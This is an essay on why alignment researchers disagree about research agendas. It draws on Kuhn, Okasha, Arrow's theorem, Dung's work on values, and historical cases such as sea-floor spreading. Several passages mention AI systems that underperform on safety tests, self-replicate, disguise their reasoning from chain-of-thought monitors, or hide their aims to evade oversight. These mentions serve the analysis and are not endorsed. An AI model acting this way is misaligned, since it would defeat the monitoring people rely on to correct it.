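# Disagreement over AI alignment research agendas: whether it is rational and whether evidence can settle it

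## What an alignment research agenda is and what there is to disagree about

AI alignment is the aim of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. It is a research problem because developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The system is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers), and the behaviour that scores well in training may differ from the behaviour the developers wanted. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces this worry back at least to Alan Turing in 1951. It dates the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when researchers thinking about highly advanced future systems began using it. Other academics and companies then took up the phrase for a much wider range of work. People who use it today disagree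 about whose intentions count and which harms matter. They also disagree about what research to do, often after reading the same papers.

A research agenda is a line of research with a problem, methods, and an account of how success would make AI systems safer. Researchers who build *evaluations of dangerous behaviour* test whether a model can, for example, copy itself to another computer or underperform on purpose when it detects a test, so that companies and regulators know which precautions the model needs. *Interpretability* researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. Someone who understood the internal computation could predict how the system will act in situations that no test covered. *Scalable oversight* is the supervision of systems that outperform their supervisors. In one version, debate, AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and researchers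 expect true claims to be easier to defend than false ones. *Agent theory*, usually known as agent foundations, is the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. Its researchers look for exact definitions of agency and optimisation, try to prove what an aligned agent would have to be like, and hope eventually to use those results to design safe systems.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links, mostly to papers and posts, into roughly 70 agendas. The 2023 edition had about 200 links and the 2024 edition about 300, but the reviewers say they also searched harder this time, and they estimate that the field is growing by only about 20% a year.

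The count of seventy is approximate. Several papers may count as one agenda because they share methods or aims, or just because the same people lead them, and the reviewers split and merged entries as they went along. They spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and left out policy and misuse. They also used language models to help filter and sort the links. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups in the review, found three papers in its entry listed under titles that did not exist, which have since been corrected. The rough sizes of the agendas are still informative. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full time, "in some sense", on adjusting models' outputs until the models behave as the developer wants, and that three work on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of what it means for two agents to be aligned.

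### Judging an agenda

Five criteria cover most of the arguments for and against an agenda. Chain-of-thought monitoring is a convenient example for applying them. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. In this agenda, a person or a second AI system checks that text for signs of cheating or deception.

*Importance* is how much harm an agenda's success would prevent. For monitoring, that depends on how much damage hidden misbehaviour could do and how much of it a reader would catch in time. Nobody can look this up, so any estimate depends on assumptions about how things would go wrong.

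*Tractability* is how much progress a given amount of money, people and time would produce. Monitoring looks tractable, since the text already exists and reading it takes little effort. But the text may not reflect the reasoning that produces the answer, and Arb Research lists several papers which report that it often does not. Other people judge tractability by track record. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives low odds to a mathematical agenda because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions". That is a fair argument about making systems capable, but people disagree about whether making them safe works the same way.

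*Scope* is how much of the alignment problem, and how wide a range of AI systems, a successful agenda would cover. Arb Research measures it in two ways. The first is which core problems the agenda would help with, from a list that the researcher David Dalrymple drew up in 2023. Monitoring would help with three of them, including AI systems that fool their human supervisors. The second is how hard alignment has to be before the agenda stops helping. Arb Research did not grade monitoring on this scale, but it put faithful reasoning text among the assumptions of the "optimistic case" and hidden messages in text among the features of the "worst case". So an agenda can address many problems and still help only if alignment is fairly easy. Some problems also attract far more work than others. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the review's companion website, lists 24 agendas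 under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under corrigibility, which means getting a system to accept correction or shutdown.

*Fruitfulness* is how far an agenda has led, or is expected to lead, to new questions and results. Arb Research counts 17 outputs on monitoring for the year. This is a crude measure because papers showing that monitoring fails count the same as papers showing that it works, though a series of informative failures is arguably fruitful too.

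*Neglectedness* is how little money and how few people an agenda already has. The estimate for monitoring is 10 to 100 full-time staff, a range too wide to be very informative. People usually care about neglectedness because of diminishing returns, since the tenth researcher on a topic probably adds more than the thousandth. But an agenda may also be short of people because most researchers looked at it and judged it hopeless.

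All five bear more on whether an agenda deserves further work, which philosophers of science call pursuit-worthiness, than on how well it has done so far.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Two researchers who reject each other's agendas may disagree about any of several things, and an experiment that would settle one disagreement may be useless for another.

People may disagree about present facts, such as whether a current model's written reasoning matches the computation behind its answer. Experimenters can test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the hint changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. Such evidence can settle a lot, although people still have to agree on what it measures. One paper listed by Arb Research argues that the reasoning can be highly informative even where it is "unfaithful".

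Forecasts are harder to test because no one can yet observe whether AI systems some years from now will still reason in readable text, or whether training will have taught them to disguise their reasoning. Researchers can extrapolate from successive models, recreate the feared conditions in a present system, or check each forecaster's track record. Each method works only if future systems resemble present ones in the relevant way, and the two sides often disagree about whether they will. Researchers will eventually learn whether many of the forecasts were right, but possibly too late for the answer to be useful.

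Now suppose the two agree that monitoring takes few resources, will probably work for a few years, and may fail on the most dangerous systems. They may still disagree about whether to pursue it because they weigh the criteria differently. One prefers the likely, moderate gain, and the other prefers a long shot that would cover the worst case. More results about monitoring will not do much to settle this disagreement. A calculation can show how much the weights would have to change to reverse the choice, and the history of other sciences may show which criteria have picked out good work. Abram Demski, an agent-theory researcher whom Arb Research quotes, describes collaborations that began as a common project and diverged until two people had "some deep disagreement in matters of taste".

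Some apparent disputes about agendas are about who is best placed to do the work. Staff at an AI company can study a model before its release and change how the company trains it. A university mathematician usually can't, and might contribute much more to agent theory than to monitoring. They could rank the agendas identically and still work on different ones. The relevant evidence is fairly ordinary information about skills, access to models, costs, and what similar groups have achieved.

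Finally, they may disagree about what alignment is for. This disagreement is partly moral and partly confusion over the word "alignment". Evidence can show who bears which harms and what the affected people want, but it cannot by itself settle whose wishes should count.

### Three concepts under one name

Jha and colleagues take up that last kind of disagreement in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They point out that anyone who calls a system aligned has to say what is being aligned and to what, and they find three common answers.

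Under *Task Reliability*, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want, so a chatbot that invents facts is misaligned. Under *Social Judiciousness*, a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens bad social trends. A recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its designers intended can be misaligned in this sense by increasing addiction or polarisation. Under *Takeover Avoidance*, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The central fear is a future system that hides its aims until humans can no longer interfere.

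| Concept | What researchers align | Standard | Source of harm | Type of aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Measurable behaviour | Developers' intentions | Not built around one | Positive |
| Social Judiciousness | Systems in real use | An external social or moral standard | Competence or incompetence | Negative |
| Takeover Avoidance | What very capable future systems optimise for | Outcomes without a takeover | Competence | Negative |

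Their main claim is that these aims compete. One reason is that people have different threat models, or accounts of where the harm comes from. For example, two people can accept the same measurements of a method that makes language models invent fewer facts, yet disagree about whether to welcome it. Someone worried about misinformation welcomes it because it reduces a harm caused by incompetence. Someone worried about takeover sees a more competent system, perhaps with a better grasp of its own situation, which could help it evade oversight or deliberately underperform in a safety test.

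The second reason is the difference between positive aims (what a system should do) and negative ones (what it should not do). The two are logically equivalent, since "everything the system does is something we want" means the same as "the system does nothing that we do not want", but in practice a developer can test a fixed task much more easily than every possible failure. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, invented facts at higher rates than its earlier GPT-4.5. A model can score better in mathematics, a positive aim, while getting worse at avoiding invention, a negative one. Chain-of-thought monitoring has the same problem. If developers train a model until its reasoning never looks objectionable, they may leave the bad behaviour in place and remove the signs that a monitor would look for.

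Researchers also differ in method. The abstract of *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* on ICML's website lists these differences as a source of tension alongside threat models and norms, while the final paper discusses them mainly in its recommendations. Researchers who study AI takeover reason about systems that do not exist yet and expect many of today's failures to disappear. Their critics study systems in use and complain that speculation distracts from concrete harms. Jha and colleagues reply that this is a difference of degree, since predicting a product's social effects and inferring real ability from a benchmark score also require speculation.

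People can also disagree about norms, such as whether a company or a more democratic process should choose a model's values. Such disagreements can go unnoticed when people use the same concept. If face recognition fails on darker-skinned people, one critic may blame unrepresentative training data, while another may object to the police having the tool at all. Better data would address the first concern but might make the second worse.

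Jha and colleagues, however, deny that the disagreement is entirely about norms. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another concept must find a takeover implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. This inference seems hasty. A researcher could think a takeover as likely as her colleagues do and still work on biased policing software, because she sees no way to make progress on preventing one, gives more weight to people whom AI systems harm now, or knows a lot about policing.

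A more modest objection is that the three aims rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues grant that some work serves all three, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, but say they have found no published argument that the aims are broadly in harmony. The claim that they conflict needs evidence too, and Jha and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether fewer invented facts really go with more capacity for scheming. They make a good case that such conflicts can arise, but nobody seems to have measured how common or serious they are.

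Jha and colleagues make five recommendations. Researchers should distinguish policy goals from the properties of models that they study, and should be open about differences of method. Conferences should have separate tracks and reviewers for the different concepts. Experimenters should name the stand-in they test, such as "preference alignment", instead of calling it "alignment". Everyone should explain the differences to policymakers, who might otherwise order an "alignment audit" without saying whether it should look for demographic bias or for the ability to self-replicate. Separate reviewers would bring more relevant expertise, but they might also deepen the existing split between the AI ethics and AI safety communities, which mostly cite their own members, according to a 2025 study that Jha and colleagues cite.

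Researchers also describe the goals of alignment vaguely. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) argues that language-technology researchers confuse the behaviour they want, such as less toxicity, with the moral idea that is supposed to justify it, and write "human values" when they have considered only general preferences.

### A "pre-paradigmatic" field

Many alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", a term that comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Dovetail, an agent-foundations group, explains in *Pre-paradigmatic* that the field has no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress, but that people broadly agree on a cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm.

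Arb Research's difficulties in classifying the field are decent evidence for the label "pre-paradigmatic". Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the reviewers replaced the top division of their classification, "control" against "understanding", with "black-box" against "white-box", roughly whether researchers work from a model's behaviour or from its internals. They also tried automatic clustering and were unimpressed by the result. Particular agendas look more settled, though. The review lists 44 outputs for one interpretability technique alone, with shared tools and benchmarks. So the label fits the field as a whole better than it fits the parts. The "pre-" also implies that a shared paradigm is coming, and a lack of agreement now is not much evidence for that.

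In such a field, a good result may persuade only the people who already accepted the test. Can two well-informed researchers rationally disagree about which agenda to pursue, or is at least one of them mistaken? How much of the disagreement can evidence resolve? And how should the field divide its people and money while the disagreement lasts?

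## Why people who share criteria can still choose differently

Two researchers can agree that a good agenda is tractable, broad in scope and fruitful, and still choose different agendas. Kuhn (1977) made the same point about scientific theories in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. He had written earlier that scientists cannot settle the choice between theories by proof, and critics accused him of making science "a matter of mob psychology". He replied that scientists have good reasons for their choices and mostly share them, but that two competent people with the same reasons can choose different theories.

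### Kuhn's argument

Kuhn starts with five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, meaning its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories about related matters. It should have broad scope, with consequences well beyond the facts it was first meant to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or unnoticed relations among known ones. Kuhn agrees with the traditional view that these criteria are vital, and he doesn't claim the list is complete.

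Scientists who share criteria can apply them differently because each criterion is imprecise. For example, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy in one sense but not in another. Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough features of planetary motion, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, while Ptolemy needed two. But predicting a planet's position on a given night, which most astronomers did for a living, took about the same amount of calculation in either system.

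Even accuracy, which Kuhn considers the most decisive of the five criteria, can leave the choice between theories open. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. Chemists had hardly tried to do that with the older phlogiston theory, but it could explain why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. A chemist had to decide which facts mattered more, and could choose either theory without violating any of the criteria.

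The criteria also conflict. The physics of Copernicus's time explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the earth stands still, so Ptolemy's system was clearly more consistent with it. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death, so Kepler must have had other reasons for taking it up. If nobody had taken it up, astronomers would never have made the improvements that later counted in its favour. Similarly, some of the evidence for a research agenda will exist only if people work on the agenda before they have that evidence.

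The philosopher of science Samir Okasha argues in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011) that imprecision in the criteria is really part of the conflict between them. Anyone who finds "simplicity" ambiguous can split it into ease of calculation and economy of explanation. Each is then clear enough, and the remaining question is how much weight to give each. The scope of an agenda, which Arb Research measured in two ways, can be split similarly.

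Kuhn concludes that the criteria "function not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it". If they were rules, everyone who applied them correctly would choose the same theory. As values, they are more like free speech and the preservation of life, which most people care about and have to weigh against each other when they clash. He thinks this is better for science, because if all scientists followed one procedure, they would all adopt or reject a new theory at the same moment, and nobody would develop it long enough to find out whether it was any good.

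In *Values in Science* (1983), Ernan McMullin distinguishes *evaluating* a theory, which is judging how far it has some characteristic such as simplicity, from *valuing* that characteristic, which is judging how much it matters. Bohr and Einstein accepted the same predictions from quantum theory but gave different weights to a theory's characteristics. Einstein thought that quantum theory lacked coherence, consistency with the rest of physics, and simplicity, which he tended to put first. Bohr admitted the inconsistency with classical physics but thought it unimportant beside the theory's predictive success. McMullin adds that they held different beliefs about what the world is like, so the weights explain only part of their disagreement.

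### Norton's objection

The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that calling criteria such as simplicity "values" brings back the scepticism that Kuhn claimed to reject. People usually prize a value for its own sake, whereas scientists look for simple theories because they hope simplicity will lead them to true ones. People can also choose their values, but not which criteria lead to the truth. A community that chose to read entrails would make bad predictions however sincerely it valued them. If Kuhn's criteria were values, two scientists who weighted them differently would be like a pacifist and someone who accepts killing in defence of a country. They could agree to differ, and neither would have made a factual mistake.

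Norton also objects that Kuhn never explains why his criteria are good guides to the truth. Kuhn said this would require solving the problem of induction, which is the problem of justifying inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. But a philosopher can show that a criterion works in some cases without solving the whole problem. Consistency, for example, is a useful criterion because an inconsistent theory must contain at least one false statement.

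In a 2011 course note at the University of Pittsburgh, Norton compares science with a cult that has an elaborate doctrine. The cult's members could share a stable set of criteria, find them vague and conflicting, and argue about them with reasons. The cult would then fit Kuhn's whole description and still learn nothing about the world.

This is a good objection to Kuhn's paper as an account of why science succeeds. It does much less damage to the claim that well-informed people can reasonably choose differently. Suppose Norton is right and the world determines which weights lead to true theories. Scientists still have to find out what those weights are, and until they do, their estimates may differ. At most one of two conflicting estimates is correct, but neither person need have reasoned badly. (Whether the same evidence can rationally support two different opinions is a further question.)

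According to McMullin, scientists learned over centuries that insisting on coherence and fertility (his word for fruitfulness) tends to produce more accurate theories in the long run. Medieval astronomers, for example, seemed to have to choose between Ptolemy's accurate predictions and Aristotle's coherent explanation of the heavens. Galileo showed that one science could offer both, though the world might have turned out otherwise. McMullin thinks this record adequately justifies the criteria. If so, one can call them values and still hold that experience could show them to be wrong. Kuhn similarly writes, in a passage that Norton relegates to a footnote, that scientists learn their values partly from experience.

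Alignment researchers can use only part of this reply. They can check which methods caught misbehaviour in past models, but they have no record of agendas succeeding or failing to make far more capable systems safe. The comparison with the cult is therefore somewhat uncomfortable for them, because a group can share criteria and argue carefully about them without showing that the criteria pick out agendas that work.

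Norton's objection also depends on truth being the only goal. People pursue an alignment agenda to prevent harm, and they may care about different harms. McMullin distinguishes accepting a theory as the best supported from approving it as a basis for action, and says that in practical applications the value of the outcomes counts as well as their likelihood. Choosing an agenda is a practical decision of this kind, so some of the weights in it are values in the sense that Norton wanted to keep out of theory choice.

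### Proven and untested fruitfulness

People use "fruitfulness" for two different things. One is *proven* fertility, which McMullin counts as a criterion for a good theory. It means that scientists have, over a long period, used the theory's own ideas to deal with anomalies and to extend it in new directions. The other is *untested* fertility, which is only promise. A physicist who "accepts" a theory may just be forecasting that it will offer the most fruitful research programme for the near future. Elsewhere McMullin insists that nobody can judge a theory from a "slice" of scientific work at one moment, because how a hypothesis develops over time is part of what confirms it.

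Someone who calls an alignment agenda fruitful could mean either kind of fertility. Suppose researchers who monitor chains of thought discover that these often omit the real reasons for a model's output. If they use ideas from the agenda to build a monitor that catches such cases, and the monitor reveals behaviour that nobody knew about, the agenda has shown proven fertility in McMullin's sense. If they only publish ten more papers reporting the same failure, it has shown much less.

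An agenda with three researchers can't have much of a record, so comparing it with a popular one often means comparing its promise with the other's achievements. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* raises the related problem that, in the history of science, arguments for a theory pile up partly because people work on it, and the same amount of work might have produced as many arguments for its rival. Results per researcher are therefore a fairer measure than total results. But if able people work on an agenda for years and get nowhere, that is evidence against it, and the evidence is stronger the sooner one would have expected results.

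Historical judgements of fertility are also open to dispute. McMullin took fertility as a sign that a theory is roughly right about the world, and his preferred example was the Bohr–Sommerfeld model of the atom. Schindler (2016), in *Theoretical Fertility McMullin-style*, notes that most philosophers use the word more strictly than McMullin did, for successful new predictions, and argues that the model's history does not support his inference. Experts still dispute what to infer from the fertility of a century-old theory, so confident claims about agendas a few years old deserve some suspicion.

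### A cycle

Each of Kuhn's scientists has some way of weighing the criteria and arrives at a choice. But even one person may find it hard to get a sensible overall ranking from several criteria. Suppose a funder ranks three agendas as follows (the rankings are invented).

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Evaluations | Interpretability | Agent theory |
| Scope | Interpretability | Agent theory | Evaluations |
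| Fruitfulness | Agent theory | Evaluations | Interpretability |

A natural procedure is to prefer whichever agenda does better on most of the criteria. Evaluations beat interpretability on tractability and fruitfulness, interpretability beats agent theory on tractability and scope, and agent theory beats evaluations on scope and fruitfulness. Each agenda therefore loses to another on two of the three criteria, so the procedure doesn't identify a best one.

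The funder might compare two agendas and then compare the winner with the third. If she starts with evaluations and interpretability, evaluations win and then lose to agent theory. If she starts with interpretability and agent theory, interpretability wins and then loses to evaluations. Whichever agenda she leaves until last will win. Two funders who agree about every entry in the table could therefore fund different agendas because they compared them in a different order.

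She could award two points for each first place and one for each second. Every agenda then gets three points, which is at least a consistent answer. But if she later decides that agent theory is more tractable than interpretability, though still less tractable than evaluations, agent theory rises to four points while evaluations stay at three. Agent theory now ranks above evaluations, although she has not changed her view of how those two compare on any criterion.

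### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such problems do not come from a poor choice of procedure. His subject was voting. He asked for a rule that takes each voter's ranking of the candidates and produces one overall ranking, with ties allowed. Okasha applies the proof to science by treating each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate. Arrow's four conditions then become:

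- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a consistent overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria are.
- *Weak Pareto*: if one theory is better than another on every criterion, it is better overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single criterion always gets its way, whatever the others are like.

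With three or more theories to choose from, no rule meets all four conditions. The majority procedure violates the first, since it gives no consistent ranking in the example. The points procedure violates independence. A funder who followed tractability alone would satisfy the first three conditions but violate the fourth, because tractability would be a dictator.

Okasha points out that this conclusion differs from Kuhn's. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no neutral way to choose among them. If Arrow's theorem applies, there is no acceptable way at all. That would be more worrying, and puzzling too, since scientists apparently do make sensible overall judgements. Philosophers have therefore looked for one of Arrow's conditions that theory choice doesn't have to meet.

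### Using scores

Arrow's rule uses only rankings, so it ignores how much better one theory is than another on a criterion. The economist Amartya Sen showed that voting rules can avoid the theorem's conclusion if they also use information about how much people gain or lose, and Okasha suggests the same for choosing between theories. He argues that some scientific methods already use this kind of information. Bayesian reasoners, for example, multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that theory, and the sizes of both numbers are meaningful.

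Suppose the funder could replace her rankings with scores.

| Agenda | Tractability | Scope | Fruitfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |
| Agent theory | 1 | 5 | 6 | 30 |

The order on each criterion is the same as before, but the cycle is gone. The criteria do not need a common unit. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, explains that it is enough for percentage changes to be meaningful on each scale, so that one can say a switch gains proportionally more in simplicity than it loses in fit with the data. If the funder triples all the scope scores, all the products triple and the order stays the same. If she added the scores instead, tripling the scope scores would change the leader from evaluations, with a total of 15, to interpretability, with 25.

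For this to work, the ratios between agendas' scores must be meaningful, so that one agenda can literally be twice as tractable as another. Tractability might qualify if people could agree on a unit of progress. Scope is harder, because counting the problems an agenda addresses gives small and huge ones equal weight. Okasha concedes to his critic Jacob Stegenga that such comparisons are available in only some parts of science. Grades such as "good" and "poor" might be a compromise, which Boyer-Kassem (2026) is still exploring in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. A funder who used grades would have to decide whether "good" tractability is as good as "good" scope.

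Scores also bring back Kuhn's original problem. A funder who cares more about scope could square the scope scores before multiplying, and interpretability would then beat evaluations by 432 to 160. Arrow's conditions allow this, so Sen's route makes acceptable rules possible but leaves too many of them.

In one case, the funder's goal determines how she should combine her criteria. If she wants to prevent as much harm as possible on average, she should multiply the chance that an agenda succeeds by the harm its success would prevent. She cannot then square one of the numbers because she cares about it more. This applies Norton's point about means and ends to a practical decision, and it requires that she can estimate both numbers.

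### Restricting the possible rankings

The philosopher Michael Morreau rejects the first of Arrow's conditions when it is applied to theory choice. A voting rule should handle any combination of preferences, because voters could have had different ones. But some criteria for theories are "rigid", as Okasha reports the argument. If one theory is simpler than another, it could not have been less simple and remained the same theory, so a rule for choosing theories never has to handle the reverse order. Accuracy is not rigid, since other observations could have favoured the other theory.

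Okasha granted that the criticism was fair, although some weaker versions of the condition still lead to an impossibility. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, the restriction Morreau proposes is provably compatible with Arrow's other conditions.

Agendas are probably not rigid enough for this reply to work. An agenda's scope depends partly on what the agenda is and partly on what future systems are like, so chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, could turn out to have a wide or narrow scope. Tractability is even less fixed, because one new technique can make a hopeless agenda easy. A rule for agendas therefore has to work for many possible rankings, which seem to include the cycle in the example.

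### Leaving some pairs unranked

Arrow also required a complete ranking, in which any two options are either tied or one ranks above the other. Rationality may not require this. Bradley (2013) argues in *Rational theory choice* that a more nuanced view of what rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. One way to relax the requirement is to rank one agenda above another only when it does better on every criterion, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. This rule never produces a cycle.

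In the example, the rule ranks none of the three agendas above another, so the funder may reasonably choose any of them. The rule becomes useful when some options are plainly worse. If a fourth agenda came below interpretability in all three rankings, she could reject it without deciding on any weights. The rule also explains how people with different weights sometimes agree. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, for example, Newton's physics beat its Cartesian rival on every criterion, so scientists had no reason to split. Copernicus's system had no such lead until Newton removed its conflict with physics.

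Partial rankings are most helpful if some agendas lead on all the criteria, which is probably uncommon. Broad problems tend to be hard, so agendas with greater scope tend to be less tractable. An agenda that looks good in most respects will also usually attract enough people that it is no longer neglected. Partial rankings can therefore rule out some bad agendas, but they will probably leave several of the main contenders.

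### Values in the evidence itself

The people in the examples so far have agreed on how well each agenda meets each criterion, but in practice values can affect those judgments too. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer reviewed, Leonard Dung takes it as obvious that values influence which topics scientists study. His main claim is that they also influence the results of empirical alignment research. He does not cover mathematical or conceptual work.

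One reason is that "aligned" is partly an evaluative word. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers train the first model to score well by those predictions. In a 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues let paid crowdworkers decide which answers were helpful and harmless. Dung objects that readers may underrate how helpful a long, nuanced answer is because it takes effort to read. Someone who agrees with him will conclude that the method produces less helpful models than the rankings suggest. Two people could then read the same paper and disagree about how tractable the agenda is because they disagree about what counts as helpful.

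The other reason is the harm that mistakes can do. Researchers have to decide how much evidence they need before they say that a method works, and wrongly declaring a system aligned may be far worse than wrongly declaring it misaligned. Companies and regulators may act on such statements. Dung infers that researchers must consider which error would do more harm. Norton rejects an older version of this argument. He says a scientist can report how strong the evidence is without making an ethical judgement, and that ethics comes in when someone decides what to do about it. Separating reporting from deciding would help in alignment research too. A research team could report how often a hidden harmful behaviour survived safety training and let others decide whether that is too often. But this doesn't solve the problem for claims that a system is "aligned", because those claims include a value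 judgement.

Researchers could instead state their results conditionally, as claims about what follows if helpfulness means whatever crowdworkers rate as helpful. Dung accepts that this might work in principle but says researchers don't consistently do it. The researchers whose empirical studies he discusses never describe an assumption as ethical or normative in their abstracts. This is a small sample that he picked himself, and he says only a comprehensive review could show how common the practice is. He also accepts that some work, such as interpretability research on very simple systems, may involve few value judgements.

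He therefore proposes that researchers state their most important value assumptions, especially the controversial ones, check which results depend on them, and present some results as conditional on them. He also proposes that they examine each other's assumptions as rigorously as the technical work, and ask ethicists and panels of ordinary citizens to do the same. He thinks public opinion should inform researchers without binding them, because in a liberal society people are free to try to improve the world in ways the majority doesn't endorse.

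Dung also wants more public funding because he thinks a few profit-seeking companies do most of the leading work. These companies may prefer research that improves their image, and could distort the whole field's priorities, as tobacco companies did when they funded researchers who denied that smoking causes cancer. Dung doesn't show that universities would choose better agendas. His fallback argument is that a wider range of funders would bring a wider range of assumptions, which would make hidden assumptions easier to notice. That seems right, though a wider range of funders would probably also increase disagreement about agendas.

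### Taste, ethics or belief

To find out why two people weigh tractability and scope differently, it can help to imagine that they came to agree on all the consequences of funding each agenda, including how likely it is to succeed and whom it would protect and from what.

If that would end their disagreement, their weights reflected beliefs about what produces results. One may value tractability because she thinks sciences advance by solving the problems they can already solve. The other may value scope because he thinks easy work on present models will be useless for much more capable ones. These are claims about the world, and Norton is right that people can't make them true by choosing them. The history of other sciences is relevant evidence, and so are tests of whether methods developed on weaker models still work on stronger ones.

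If they would still disagree, the difference is probably ethical. One might care more about people alive now, and the other about preventing a catastrophe later. They can argue about this, and one may persuade the other that her own position has consequences she doesn't accept.

Two people may think two agendas would have equally good consequences and still choose differently because of taste, for example because one of them likes proving theorems. Kuhn denied that theory choice was a matter of taste in this sense, because scientists can ask each other for reasons and discuss them. Taste is a sensible basis for choosing one's own work, since people tend to do better work on problems they enjoy, but it is a bad reason for a funder to reject other people's proposals.

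People can't always tell which of these they are dealing with, even in their own case. McMullin observes that young scientists learn how much each criterion matters by watching others, not from a method book. So a researcher's preference that feels like taste may reflect knowledge she can't put into words, or it may just be the habit of the group that trained her. She can find out a little by writing down her weights before assessing any agendas, then checking whether small changes to the weights would alter the result, as they sometimes do with real survey answers. If she keeps adjusting the weights until her favourite agenda comes first, she must have chosen it for some other reason.

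## How research programmes competed in other sciences

When Copernicus began working on a sun-centred astronomy, he had no developed system to compare with Ptolemy's, so he can't have chosen the sun-centred approach because it was simpler or more accurate. He must have thought that further repairs would never make Ptolemy's system both simple and accurate, and that he might do better by starting from a different idea. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that many scientific disputes are like this. Scientists seem to disagree about which theory is better now, but their more immediate disagreement is about which one deserves further work.

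Lichtenstein distinguishes a theory's *success*, which is how well it currently explains and predicts, from its *pursuit-worthiness*, which is how much it deserves further work. Expected future success is one reason to pursue a theory, but a research programme may also deserve work because it addresses important questions or has a good method for approaching them. A programme can therefore be worth pursuing before it has answered anything. *Rationally warranted promise* gives a narrower account, in which competent scientists weigh a theory's prospects of becoming accurate, explanatory and coherent.

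After Copernicus published his system, astronomers agreed more than one might expect about how successful it was. Many admired him for eliminating the equant, the off-centre point around which planetary motion was uniform in Ptolemy's system. But Tycho Brahe and a group of astronomers at Wittenberg used Copernicus's techniques in earth-centred systems. Astronomers also widely agreed that a moving earth conflicted with Aristotle's physics. Galileo and others treated this conflict as a reason to develop a new physics, so a theory's weakness can be part of its appeal.

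Lichtenstein accepts that beliefs about what is true matter too. An astronomer who is confident that the earth stands still has a good reason to keep working on Ptolemy's system. This makes the thesis hard to test, because that astronomer would behave the same way whether the belief or a separate judgement about the system's prospects came first.

### Magnetic stripes on the sea floor

Lichtenstein's most detailed case is a dispute among geologists in the 1960s. Harry Hess had proposed that molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges (undersea mountain chains), then hardens and moves outwards on both sides. This process, called sea-floor spreading, would explain how continents could drift apart, though most geologists doubted that they did. Maurice Ewing, who directed Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, thought the ridges had risen without any spreading. His theory explained most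 of the same facts, according to *Plate Tectonics and Inter-Theory Relations*, a set of slides on Henry Frankel's history of the controversy.

Both sides knew that research ships had recorded a striped pattern of magnetism on the ocean floor. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the stripes by combining Hess's proposal with another controversial idea, that the earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. (Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently.) Some rocks keep the direction the magnetic field had when they formed. If new floor forms at a ridge and moves away, the floor that forms after the field reverses will have the opposite magnetism. Several reversals should produce alternating stripes parallel to the ridge, with the same sequence on either side.

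Lamont's researchers preferred an explanation that required neither spreading nor reversals. James Heirtzler and Xavier Le Pichon suggested in 1965 that strongly magnetic material had come up through cracks in a stationary crust. Their colleagues also had rock and sediment samples from near the Mid-Atlantic Ridge that seemed much too old, since the floor there should have been young if Hess was right.

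Hess replied that some of the samples had the wrong labels or dates. He was partly right, since retesting showed that one basalt sample with a published age of about 30 million years was 3 million years old. But researchers kept finding some sediments of unexpected ages. Geologists explained these only after they had accepted continental drift, by supposing that sediment had moved across faults and that parts of the ridge did not spread.

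Everyone could agree that the ages were a problem for the new hypothesis. Lichtenstein thinks the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a model of the stripes had to explain the ages immediately or could leave them for later. Lamont's researchers wanted to start from their own data and avoid controversial assumptions, while Vine and Matthews were willing to combine two such assumptions and see what followed. Heirtzler later recalled that "we were data-oriented at Lamont", and that sea-floor spreading had seemed esoteric and remote from the observatory's daily work.

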